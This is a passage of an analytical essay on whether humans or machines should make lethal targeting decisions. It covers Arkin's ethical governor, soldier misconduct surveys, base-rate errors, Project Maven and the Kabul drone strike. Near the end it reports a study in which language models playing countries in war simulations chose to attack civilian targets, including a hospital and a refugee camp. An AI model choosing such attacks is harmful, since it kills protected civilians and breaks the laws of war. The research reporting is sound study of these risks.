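2. In some kinds of attack, that means is an autonomous weapon, or will be one day.
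3. Whatever an army gains by insisting on a human decision in those attacks does not justify the extra deaths.
4. So in those attacks the army should let the machine decide.

The claim in the first step is close to existing law. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian deaths. Whether a machine is the safer means has to be measured, and the answer may be different for a radar contact at sea than for a man in a village street.

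The third step gives the argument its moral force. A defender of this view thinks that an officer who keeps the decision in human hands, knowing that more civilians will die, sacrifices them for his own side's moral comfort. That charge is fair against someone who wants humans to decide so that his country can feel it fights decently. It is less fair to Heyns or Sparrow, who believe that the attacker owes the person under attack a human decision. Many civilians might still prefer the safer weapon.

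The argument compares individual attacks and leaves out how many there will be. If a machine halves the number of civilians killed by mistake per attack, but its owner then attacks three times as often, 50 percent more civilians will die by mistake.

### Arkin, Riesen and Baker

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin gave six reasons to expect that machines will one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who someone is. It feels no fear or anger. It need not suffer from the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the crew of the Vincennes. It may have better sensors than people, and it can combine information from more sources faster. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report their crimes, which might deter such crimes.

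Some of these advantages don't require a machine to decide anything. A robot that reports crimes could be unarmed. A drone pilot in Nevada is in no danger either, so he can wait as long as a robot can. The case for letting a machine decide therefore rests mainly on better perception and on the absence of feelings that distort judgment.

Arkin was convinced that machines could outdo human soldiers, though he didn't claim that robots would be perfect or that any existing robot was better than a soldier. He listed unsolved "daunting problems", including telling combatants from civilians and turning treaties into a form a machine can use, and he thought it too early to say whether the work would succeed. His conviction goes further than his evidence, because most of that evidence concerns how badly soldiers behave, which doesn't show that machines can behave better.

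The American philosopher Erich Riesen argues that a state has strong reason to use an autonomous weapon even if the weapon follows the laws of war only as well as the average system under human control, because fewer young people will come home with trauma or guilt. His post on the Blog of the APA, *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, builds on Bradley Strawser's argument for drones, which held that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle to psychological harm and to what he calls moral risk, the risk of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing.

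Part of this benefit comes from spreading the blame. Riesen imagines a strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians, and asks whether one commander or a panel of eleven should decide. Even if both are equally likely to be right, he prefers the panel, because he thinks guilt, like pain, is worse when one person bears a large amount than when many people share the same total. With an autonomous weapon, the designers, testers and regulators would share the guilt.

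Sparrow wanted the reverse, a person the relatives could identify. Riesen admits that a drone pilot might become careless if he felt less responsible, but he says diffused responsibility cannot change how a machine behaves. That is true, but the engineers who test the machine and the officers who launch it can still become careless.

Since Riesen asks only that machines perform as well as humans, this argument promises civilians no benefit, and the claim in the first step above does not support it. His separate argument about civilians is close to Zając's point that an army can wait, or use weapons that don't kill, when it risks only a machine. He cites the engineer John Canning's idea of a machine that would attack a man's rifle rather than the man. Riesen argues only against banning autonomous weapons now. He sets aside arms races and cost, and does not conclude that armies should use the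 weapons, all things considered.

The philosopher Deane Baker holds that autonomous weapons carry out the intentions of the people who use them, according to *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz. He therefore rejects the idea that human and machine are rival judges, since nobody cedes the decision to kill to a machine. In his view, accuracy matters as it does for a rifle, and a commander who picks the more accurate weapon is still the one who decides. Baker claims that the weapons can comply with law and ethics *in principle*, which does not establish that any particular weapon will. Renic and Schwarz reply that engineers train these systems instead of simply programming them, and that frequent updates make them hard to verify. The more a weapon's behaviour depends on its training, the less a commander can be said to have intended each result.

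### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan also designed an "ethical governor" at his Georgia Tech laboratory, with support from the Army Research Office. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. The governor is software placed between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the parts that carry it out.

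Before a mission, people write the rules as constraints. Each one combines a logical condition with an explanation in ordinary language. One constraint, for example, forbids an attack if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints taken from the laws of war stay in a permanent store, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission. The rules of engagement go into a temporary store for the mission. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

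1. It turns data from sensors and intelligence into statements, such as "the target is inside the approved zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks whether the robot is certain enough of what the target is. If not, the robot holds fire and may move to get a better view.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would breach even one of them, the governor blocks it.
4. It looks for an order that requires the attack. If there is none, the robot holds fire.
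5. It compares the available weapons and release points, looking for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. It then weighs that harm against the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the harm is too great in every case, the governor blocks the attack.
6. Whenever it blocks an attack, it reports to the operator which constraint was responsible.

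The fourth step would have kept such a robot from attacking the girl with the goats in Scharre's account unless someone had ordered attacks on enemy scouts. If someone had, and no other rule protected her, the later steps would not have allowed for mercy.

The team built a prototype and ran it on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although the blast might have killed the people in the taxi.

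These tests showed that the software could apply its rules to the facts it received. In both, the drone had already confidently identified the enemy, which is the hardest part of the task in a real war. The designers described accurate identification as a major assumption of their research. They also made up the weapons' statistics and the limits on civilian harm for the demonstration. The governor controlled no real weapon, and nobody compared its decisions with those of soldiers facing the same scenes.

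The scale in the fifth step also determines what counts as proportionate. At importance 2 the prototype permitted a low level of harm to civilians, and at 5 a high one. Whoever fills in such a table decides how much harm to civilians a target justifies in attacks they will never see. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, doubts that even the extensive law of war is detailed enough to turn into a program. That objection is strongest for proportionality and much weaker for a rule such as keeping bombs away from a listed hospital.

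Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, which defends Arkin's approach, uses such a case. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The article argues that a drone with Arkin's software would not have fired on its own, because it would have held the hospital's coordinates or recognised a red cross on the roof. But the American military's investigation found that the gunship had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and that the hospital had no such emblem that the crew could readily see at night. If nobody had loaded the list, Arkin's software would have had no coordinates to check. Software could keep the weapon unarmed until the list was loaded, which would be an improvement on a hurried crew, but a crewed aircraft could have the same lock.

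The reasons the governor gives are limited too. Arkin distrusts neural networks for ethical decisions because they cannot explain how they reached a result. The Dakota Digital Academy article replies that people often make up their reasons afterwards. But even if the governor didn't use a neural network, a modern weapon would probably need one to recognise its targets. The governor could then report that it held fire because of a cemetery, but not why the network had classified the mourners as soldiers.

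The design allowed operators to override the governor. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) discussed what such overrides would mean and built a prototype of a second program, which advises on responsibility before a mission. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. Asked whether the Defense Department meant to use the system, he said that people who hand in a project get "little or no feedback".

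### What soldiers in Iraq said about themselves

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, which visited Iraq between August and October 2006. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, and for the first time it asked about ethics. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, according to the Army's own release, Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. By mistreatment the team meant damaging Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking someone, when it was not necessary. Human Rights First listed these shares of troops who agreed with statements about civilians:

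| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture is acceptable to get information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a non-combatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

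These figures do not describe American troops in general, because the team chose units that had seen the most combat, as the Associated Press reported. Published accounts of the survey also disagree. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give 44 per cent, not 55, as the share of soldiers who would report a killing, and say that 13 per cent had damaged property and 6 per cent had hit or kicked someone. The survey measured what people were willing to admit, and it did not count mistaken attacks.

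An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* found the results reassuring, saying that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. That may be true of torture, but some troops admitted hitting or kicking civilians.

The survey does link misconduct to emotion. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels, and Arkin adds that violations were more common among those who had lost a team member. But troops who had seen heavy combat were also nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians, and combat could have produced both the anger and the abuse. In a later sample, Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best, and that post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they controlled for combat.

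They also tested training as a remedy. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in one brigade in Iraq led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about scenes from war films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of the soldiers sampled said they had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily, against 5 per cent of those sampled about three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The test had no comparison group, the fighting in Iraq had eased by the second survey, and soldiers may have repeated the answers they had heard in training. Even so, the result casts some doubt on Arkin's conclusion that it seems unrealistic to expect normal people to keep the laws of war in battle, even with training. If such a short discussion can cut abuse by half, armies should compare the machine with soldiers who have had the training.

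### What anger, tiredness and sympathy do to judgment

Experiments support Arkin's suspicion of anger more directly. In 2010 the psychologists Jolie Baumann and David DeSteno asked volunteers to decide quickly whether people in photographs were holding guns or harmless objects. Angry volunteers more often mistook a harmless object for a gun, but they were no more likely to mistake a gun for a harmless object. In war, the first mistake could lead a soldier to attack an unarmed person. The volunteers were not soldiers, though, and they were not under fire.

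Exhaustion also affects moral judgment. William Killgore and colleagues found in 2007 that American service members took longer to answer emotionally charged moral dilemmas after 53 hours awake than when rested. In a 2010 study of Norwegian officer cadets, Olav Kjellevold Olsen and colleagues found that lack of sleep worsened the cadets' moral reasoning and made them rely more on rules. Both studies tested answers on paper, but they suggest that tired officers judge subtle moral questions poorly, which counts against relying on human judgment at the end of a three-day battle.

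Sympathy is harder to classify as good or bad. Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe (2017) studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. People who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to see it harmed. People who felt more empathy for their own group showed the opposite pattern. A soldier's love for his friends may therefore make him more dangerous to strangers. It may also keep him from reporting civilian casualties. An official subcommittee on military justice, quoted by Time, named loyalty to comrades as one possible reason why troops fail to report them.

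So a machine without feelings would lack both a source of abuse and a source of restraint. Arkin cites a report by the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall that only 15 per cent of the men he interviewed after Second World War battles had fired at the enemy. Later historians have doubted that Marshall gathered such figures systematically. If Marshall was right, reluctance to kill was very common, and what Arkin counts as a military failing saved many lives.

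Arkin does not want to discard every emotion. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab has published a design for an "ethical adaptor", which changes a robot's behaviour using a stand-in for moral emotions such as guilt. He apparently hopes to keep guilt's effect on conduct and leave out rage. Whether guilt can work without being felt is partly an engineering question, because a civilian only needs the robot to stop attacking.

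### Killing without passion

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and fear cause atrocities, but they object in *Crimes of Dispassion* that many of the worst killings in modern history were carried out without passion. Officials sorted people into categories, subordinates processed them, and nobody needed to hate anyone in particular. Autonomous weapons might reduce the crimes that soldiers commit in fury but make dispassionate ones easier.

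Renic and Schwarz's earliest detailed case is the Second Boer War of 1899–1902. Under Herbert Kitchener, British columns drove guerrillas across the country as if hunting game, counted the week's "bag" of killed, wounded and captured, and cleared the land of women and children. In the Nazi camps, prisoners wore coloured triangles that marked them as political prisoners, Jews, homosexuals or other categories. Renic and Schwarz use the camps to show how far classification can strip people of individuality, and say they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

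In Vietnam, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who had run the Ford Motor Company, tried to manage the war by numbers, mainly the body count. This rewarded units for killing, and a conical hat or loose black clothes could be enough to make someone a suspect. In the American drone campaigns, officials first promised to kill only confirmed terrorists of the highest rank, but the standard later loosened. An intelligence source said a target became "just a 'selector' to an analyst". Barack Obama later said the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

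Renic and Schwarz borrow three processes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part in killing. Approval from above makes people readier to accept violence. Routine divides the work into small tasks, so people have few occasions to ask whether it is right. Dehumanising the victims weakens the sense that moral rules protect them. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons intensify all three, because operators defer to a system they don't understand, many people each handle a small technical part, and the weapon represents the target only as a pattern in data. They think the process also degrades the person who kills, because he stops making his own judgments.

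### Whether the fault lies in the machine or the policy

People, not autonomous weapons, caused the harm in the historical cases. Most of those who died because the British cleared the Boer farms died of disease in the camps to which they had been moved, not because a soldier misjudged a target. McNamara's statistics did harm because he measured the wrong thing. A machine with a governor like Arkin's would not have fired on Vietnamese farmers if it could tell them from guerrillas and its owners had wanted it to make that distinction. Human feeling also failed to stop these policies, although thousands of people were in a position to object. In Vietnam, the body count gave angry men a reward for killing villagers.

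Renic and Schwarz also attribute the drone campaigns' dehumanisation mainly to policy, and note that many accounts from drone crews describe intimacy and strain. All this suggests that the cases count first against whoever wrote the categories and set the quotas.

It does not vindicate the machines, which would make a policy of killing by category easier to carry out and remove most of the people who might refuse. The governor offers little protection against such a policy because it enforces whatever prohibitions its owners load and carries out whatever attacks they require. As the Dakota Digital Academy article concedes, another army could make firing the default.

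Another objection is that a weapon can act only on categories its sensors can detect, while whether a man is a fighter often depends on what he has done or means to do. Designers are therefore tempted to substitute things they can measure, such as his age, his movements or the company he keeps. Bellaby describes "signature strikes", in which American forces attacked men whose names they didn't know because their behaviour fitted a pattern linked to militants. People ordered those strikes, so human control did not prevent the substitution. But a person who notices that the armed men are dancing at a wedding can disregard the pattern, whereas a machine can do so only if its designers gave it some way to recognise a wedding. The objection is serious for weapons that target people in towns, but barely applies to one that attacks radar stations.

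### What would decide between the two accounts

Arkin and his critics make different predictions, and records that armies already hold could test some of them. If strong emotion is the main danger, mistaken attacks and abuses should cluster in units that have just lost men or gone without sleep. Drone crews, who are in no danger, should make fewer mistakes than ground troops with the same rules and equally good information. If impersonal systems are the main danger, a larger share of civilian deaths should come from attacks that went as planned, where calm people approved a bad category or a high limit on civilian deaths. Investigators could sort past cases by cause. Renic and Schwarz cite a finding by the analyst Larry Lewis that nearly half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, but a misidentification may come from fear, poor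 cameras or a careless definition of the enemy.

The most useful evidence would compare what soldiers were permitted to do with what they did. Suppose a headquarters loosens its rules so that crews may strike any group of men carrying rifles. If crews often decline strikes that the new rules allow, and later inquiry shows that many of those men were shepherds or guards, human feeling is protecting civilians whom an obedient machine would have struck. If crews make every strike the rules allow, and some they forbid, replacing them with a machine would remove little restraint. Armies record the strikes they carry out much more carefully than those their crews decline, so the cases that would support human judgment are the most likely to be missing from the files.

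## How accurate people and machines are at choosing targets

Armies often fail to find out who died in an attack, even when they record it. So nobody knows how often soldiers choose a wrong target, which is the error rate a machine would have to beat. The claims that armies and companies publish are hard to compare because people use the word "accuracy" for three different tasks.

### Aim, recognition and legal judgment

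The simplest task is hitting the chosen point. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the weapons land, which is a few metres for modern satellite-guided bombs. Recognition means identifying what is at that point, such as a tank, a tractor or a man with a spade. Legal judgment means deciding whether the law permits an attack on it, given who else is nearby and what the attack would achieve.

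Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at the next. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber dropped five guided bombs on a building in Belgrade and hit it. Intelligence officers had identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, but it was the Chinese embassy, and the bombs killed three people. A camera system may also correctly label a man as a soldier with a rifle at his feet but fail to recognize that he has thrown the rifle down to surrender and that the law therefore forbids attacking him.

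When a manufacturer calls a weapon precise, it usually means the weapon hits where it is aimed. Good aim lets an army use a smaller bomb and spare the people next door, but it doesn't protect someone the army has mistaken for an enemy. The dispute about whether people or machines should decide is about recognizing targets and judging whether an attack is legal.

### When formulas beat experts

Psychologists have compared people with formulas since the 1940s, though mostly outside war. The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In each, experts and a formula predicted the same outcome, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or whether a trainee would pass a course. The experts could combine the facts as they liked, while the formula gave each fact a fixed weight based on past cases. The formula did about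 as well as the experts or better in all but one comparison. In one study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reading their files. A formula that used only the student's rank at school and an aptitude score did at least as well.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared experts' judgments with formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The experts' experience made little difference. They did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person concerned, which counts against the view that human judgment is good because people meet those they judge.

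*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared a program's predictions with the decisions of judges in New York City. The judges decided whether people under arrest should wait for trial at home or in jail, and the law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would not come back to court. The researchers took more than 750,000 cases from 2008 to 2013, trained the program on some of them to predict that risk from the defendant's age, charge and criminal record, and tested it on others. If the program had chosen whom to jail, it could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no rise in failures to appear. The judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released did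 not return.

Testing this was hard because nobody can know whether a defendant whom the judge jailed would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges released more people than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their later conduct was on record. The program then picked which of these to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges, and the researchers compared its results with those judges' results.

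### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone sensible would overrule the formula. A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

The exception is narrower than it looks, because most details that strike an expert as special are neither as easy to verify nor as decisive as a broken leg. Meehl warned that experts would see broken legs where there were none. He and Grove found that experts clearly did better than the formula in only eight of the 136 studies. They thought the most likely explanation for those eight was a mixture of chance and information that the experts had and the formula lacked.

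Decisive facts that a machine lacks may be more common in war, since a weapon's sensors register only what is in front of them. A liaison officer, for example, may know that the trucks on the screen belong to a charity that telephoned that morning. But that knowledge helps only if it reaches whoever decides whether to strike. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drone strikes killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen in Gaza. The charity had cleared its route with the army, but the army's own inquiry found that the plan had not reached the drone crew. A machine connected to the list of cleared convoys would have been better placed than the crew to identify the convoy. A person is harder to replace when the decisive fact is one that nobody thought to put on a list, as when Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles.

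### What New York's courts have and war lacks

The bail program drew on hundreds of thousands of similar cases. Wars provide fewer cases, and these change with the country, the season, and the enemy's equipment and habits. A formula based on last year's fighters may be out of date before anyone has tested it.

The courts also recorded whether each released defendant came back. After an air strike, people may never learn who was killed. Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian harm, had counted at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the American-led coalition's campaign in Iraq and Syria, while the coalition had admitted 1,437. Even if the Airwars count is too high, a program trained on the coalition's own files would treat many attacks on civilians as examples to follow. When a crew holds fire, usually nobody checks whether the man they spared was a fighter. In New York, the outcome was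 missing only for defendants whom the judge jailed, and even that was difficult to deal with.

Finally, an enemy can change almost anything a camera picks up, whereas a defendant can't easily change his criminal record. Scharre describes a test of this in a later book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers trained a detection system on marines walking about, then challenged eight marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would probably have noticed the box, but people can be fooled too. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO pilots bombed dummy tanks that Serbian forces had set up.

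These points matter more for some targets than for others. The civilian research is a fair guide to identifying incoming missiles, because their speeds and flight paths are known and testers can fire as many dummies at a ship's defences as they can afford. It is a much weaker guide to telling guerrillas from farmers in the same clothes, although more accurate judgment would help civilians most there.

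### Why most of the men a system flags may be civilians

Even a good detector will be wrong about most of the people it flags if its targets are rare enough. Suppose an army searches a district of 10,000 men, of whom 2 per cent are fighters and the rest civilians. Its system detects 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the civilians. It would then flag 180 fighters and 980 civilians, so about 84 per cent of the men it flagged would be civilians.

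| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Civilians | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged men are fighters, or about 15.5 per cent. If the army attacked all the flagged men, it would make more than five mistaken attacks for each fighter it hit. The army could truthfully call the system 90 per cent accurate, because it classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 men correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate by the same measure.

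In general, if *b* is the share of fighters in the population (the base rate), *d* the share of fighters whom the system detects and *f* the share of civilians whom it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged men who are fighters is:

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

How often the system is right when it flags someone depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people in view who are fighters. If the army points the same system at a trench line where half the men in view are fighters, 90 per cent of those it flags will be fighters. To match that in the district, the army would have to cut the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

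A second check would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Another system with the same error rates would then reduce the 1,160 flagged men to 162 fighters and 98 civilians, so 62 per cent of those left would be fighters. But two systems that both mistake a spade for a rifle will wrongly flag the same men, and an analyst who looks at the same blurred picture may repeat the mistake.

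To interpret an error rate, readers need to know what it is a percentage of. Journalists reported an error rate of about 10 per cent for Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants. It would be far worse if 10 per cent of all civilians were on such a list than if 10 per cent of the people on the list were civilians.

The same arithmetic applies to people. If one driver in 10,000 at a checkpoint is a bomber and the soldier wrongly suspects one harmless driver in a hundred, he will suspect about a hundred harmless drivers for every bomber who comes through.

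### Project Maven

The best-documented military recognition system is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Within a week of its first combat trials, its algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

Its users were less impressed. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Special forces in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped them at times, and during one raid an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of the software's detections were wrong. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier figure. For the reason given above, a system can recognise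 most of the real vehicles in a video and still produce more false detections than true ones.

The results also depended on the landscape. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent because the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret. The scores began to recover after the Americans collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had companies retrain the algorithms, but this took time that an army may not have at the start of a war.

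Bloomberg also published a comparison of Maven with soldiers, which Nordot relayed in 2024. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. The comparison is about finding large military machines. It does not include how often soldiers or Maven mistook a tractor for a tank, or measure how well either can tell whether a man is a civilian.

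According to Manson, Maven's team struggled to say whether its algorithms were better than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also thought the comparison was unfair, since an algorithm can search far more ground than any analyst and pass what it finds to a person for checking. That is a good argument for using software to search, but it depends on a person making the decision.

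These scores are several years old, and Maven has changed a lot since. The Pentagon now uses a much larger platform, Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence and helps officers match weapons to targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using the system had matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. CSIS adds that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed. At 1,000 targets a day, an error rate of 2 per cent would mean 20 wrong targets daily.

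The newest official figures also measure speed rather than accuracy. In *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an interview published by The Cipher Brief, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the agency that ran Maven's vision models, reported that delays in processing had improved by 80 per cent in a year. He gave no error rate. He said the task is hard because the object his analysts want fills about 0.02 per cent of a satellite image, compared with about 80 per cent for a face at an airport passport gate, and its owner is usually trying to hide it. The agency has accredited two models under formal evaluation criteria, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, so it presumably has accuracy scores that it does not publish.

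Recognition on board an autonomous weapon is harder still. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the American drones she had investigated. An algorithm trained on images of Chinese ships could sometimes recognise a destroyer, but The Wire China reports that a single drop of spray could interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera.

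Some officials told Manson that they would use weak algorithms anyway in a war at sea. After commercial ships had been given time to leave an area, the officials would treat anything still there as hostile. This is a sensible use of base rates, because a system that can barely tell a warship from a trawler will make few mistakes if there are no trawlers. But it works only if fishermen have heard a warning and been able to leave.

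### What people got wrong in Kabul

An American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Maven played no part in it, according to Kraus. Three days earlier an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans, and a strike cell in Qatar was looking for the next attackers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the cell made a series of assumptions over eight hours. It had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, a common car in Kabul, and followed one that belonged to Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker who had been collecting water for people who needed it. According to Airwars, an official later told investigators that the way the driver "carefully" and "gingerly" loaded the car had counted towards the decision.

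The missile hit the car it was aimed at. Trees and an overhang hid part of the courtyard where Ahmadi had parked. CBS News reports that the video showed a child there two minutes before the launch, but that nobody noticed the child at the time. Seven children died in the strike. Officials then took a large second explosion as a sign that the car had held a bomb, although a gas or propane tank probably caused it.

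Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of law. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), he blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice mainly what supports an existing belief, as some sailors on the Vincennes seem to have done. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects to treating the strike as an honest mistake of the moment, because the cell had hours to decide, unlike a gunner at a checkpoint who fires at a speeding car. Its members were in no danger themselves, although they were afraid for the troops at the airport. This counts against the hope that people judge well when they are not under fire.

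According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, the military knew almost at once that civilians had died. But the Pentagon maintained for weeks that the mission had succeeded, withdrawing the claim only on 17 September, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. By then the New York Times had identified Ahmadi. If he had lived in a village no reporter could reach, the files might still list the strike as a success, and anyone using them to test a machine would mark the machine wrong for sparing him.

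A member of the Maven team wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project's work on drone video. He may be right about the children, because software that labels every figure in a picture doesn't lose concentration and might have marked the child everyone missed. The software would have been much less likely to save Ahmadi. A good recognition system would have correctly reported a car, some men and some containers, which the cell already knew about. The cell misjudged what the men were doing. A formula might have helped with that judgment if someone had counted how many innocent drivers in Kabul visit several addresses in a day and load heavy containers with care, but there is no sign that anyone had.

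Airwars found similar mistakes in the coalition's declassified files from Iraq and Syria. In Ramadi in November 2015, analysts saw someone dragging "an unknown heavy object". When officials reviewed the video on a 62-inch screen, the object turned out to be a smaller person. It was a child, whom the strike had killed. In Raqqa in December 2016, the coalition watched a building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there were carrying weapons. At least seven civilians died in the attack that followed. Better recognition software might have prevented both mistakes. But the files describe attacks in which something was already known to have gone wrong, so they show how people make mistakes but not how often.

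### Language models in simulated wars

Software may also help with legal judgment or fail at it. Armed forces have begun to use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to draft plans and suggest courses of action. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested what three of these models would choose to attack. Each model went through 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, from sending messages to bombing. The list included five military targets, five that served both soldiers and civilians, such as a power plant, and five civilian ones, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

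| Model | Simulations with at least one attack on a civilian target | Average attacks on civilian targets per simulation | Average attacks on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian targets, and the region made no significant difference to how often they did. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on three real attacks of the same kind. The average expected deaths for the attacks the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Attacks on dual-use targets were not necessarily unlawful, since an army may bomb a railway that carries enemy troops if the harm to civilians is not excessive.

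The models sometimes chose the hospital even though the list described it as one. That is more troubling than a low score in snow, because a better camera would not help. Still, the breach rates can make these attacks seem more frequent than they were. If all six countries used all three actions every turn, a simulation would contain 252 actions, and LLaMA's attacks on civilian targets would make up about 1.4 per cent of them. For Gemini the share would be below 0.4 per cent. One deliberate attack on a refugee camp is a war crime however many other actions were lawful, but an army would want to know both the breach rate and the share of all actions.

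The experiment cannot show that people would have done better, because no people played. Officers given the same list might never have chosen the refugee camp, or a few might have, as real commanders have done. The models were ordinary commercial versions playing whole governments. Drinkall does not claim that they predict how military versions would behave, though he thinks it plausible that some of the risks would survive retraining. All three models now have successors, but nobody appears to have published the same test on models from 2026. Guessing the result would be rash, since LLaMA attacked civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini.

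### The comparison nobody has published

No public study appears to have given people and machines the same decisions about lawful targets and compared their mistakes. In a related study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts and several language models play through a crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but differed on particular moves. The study was about decisions on escalation, which seldom have a correct answer to score them against.

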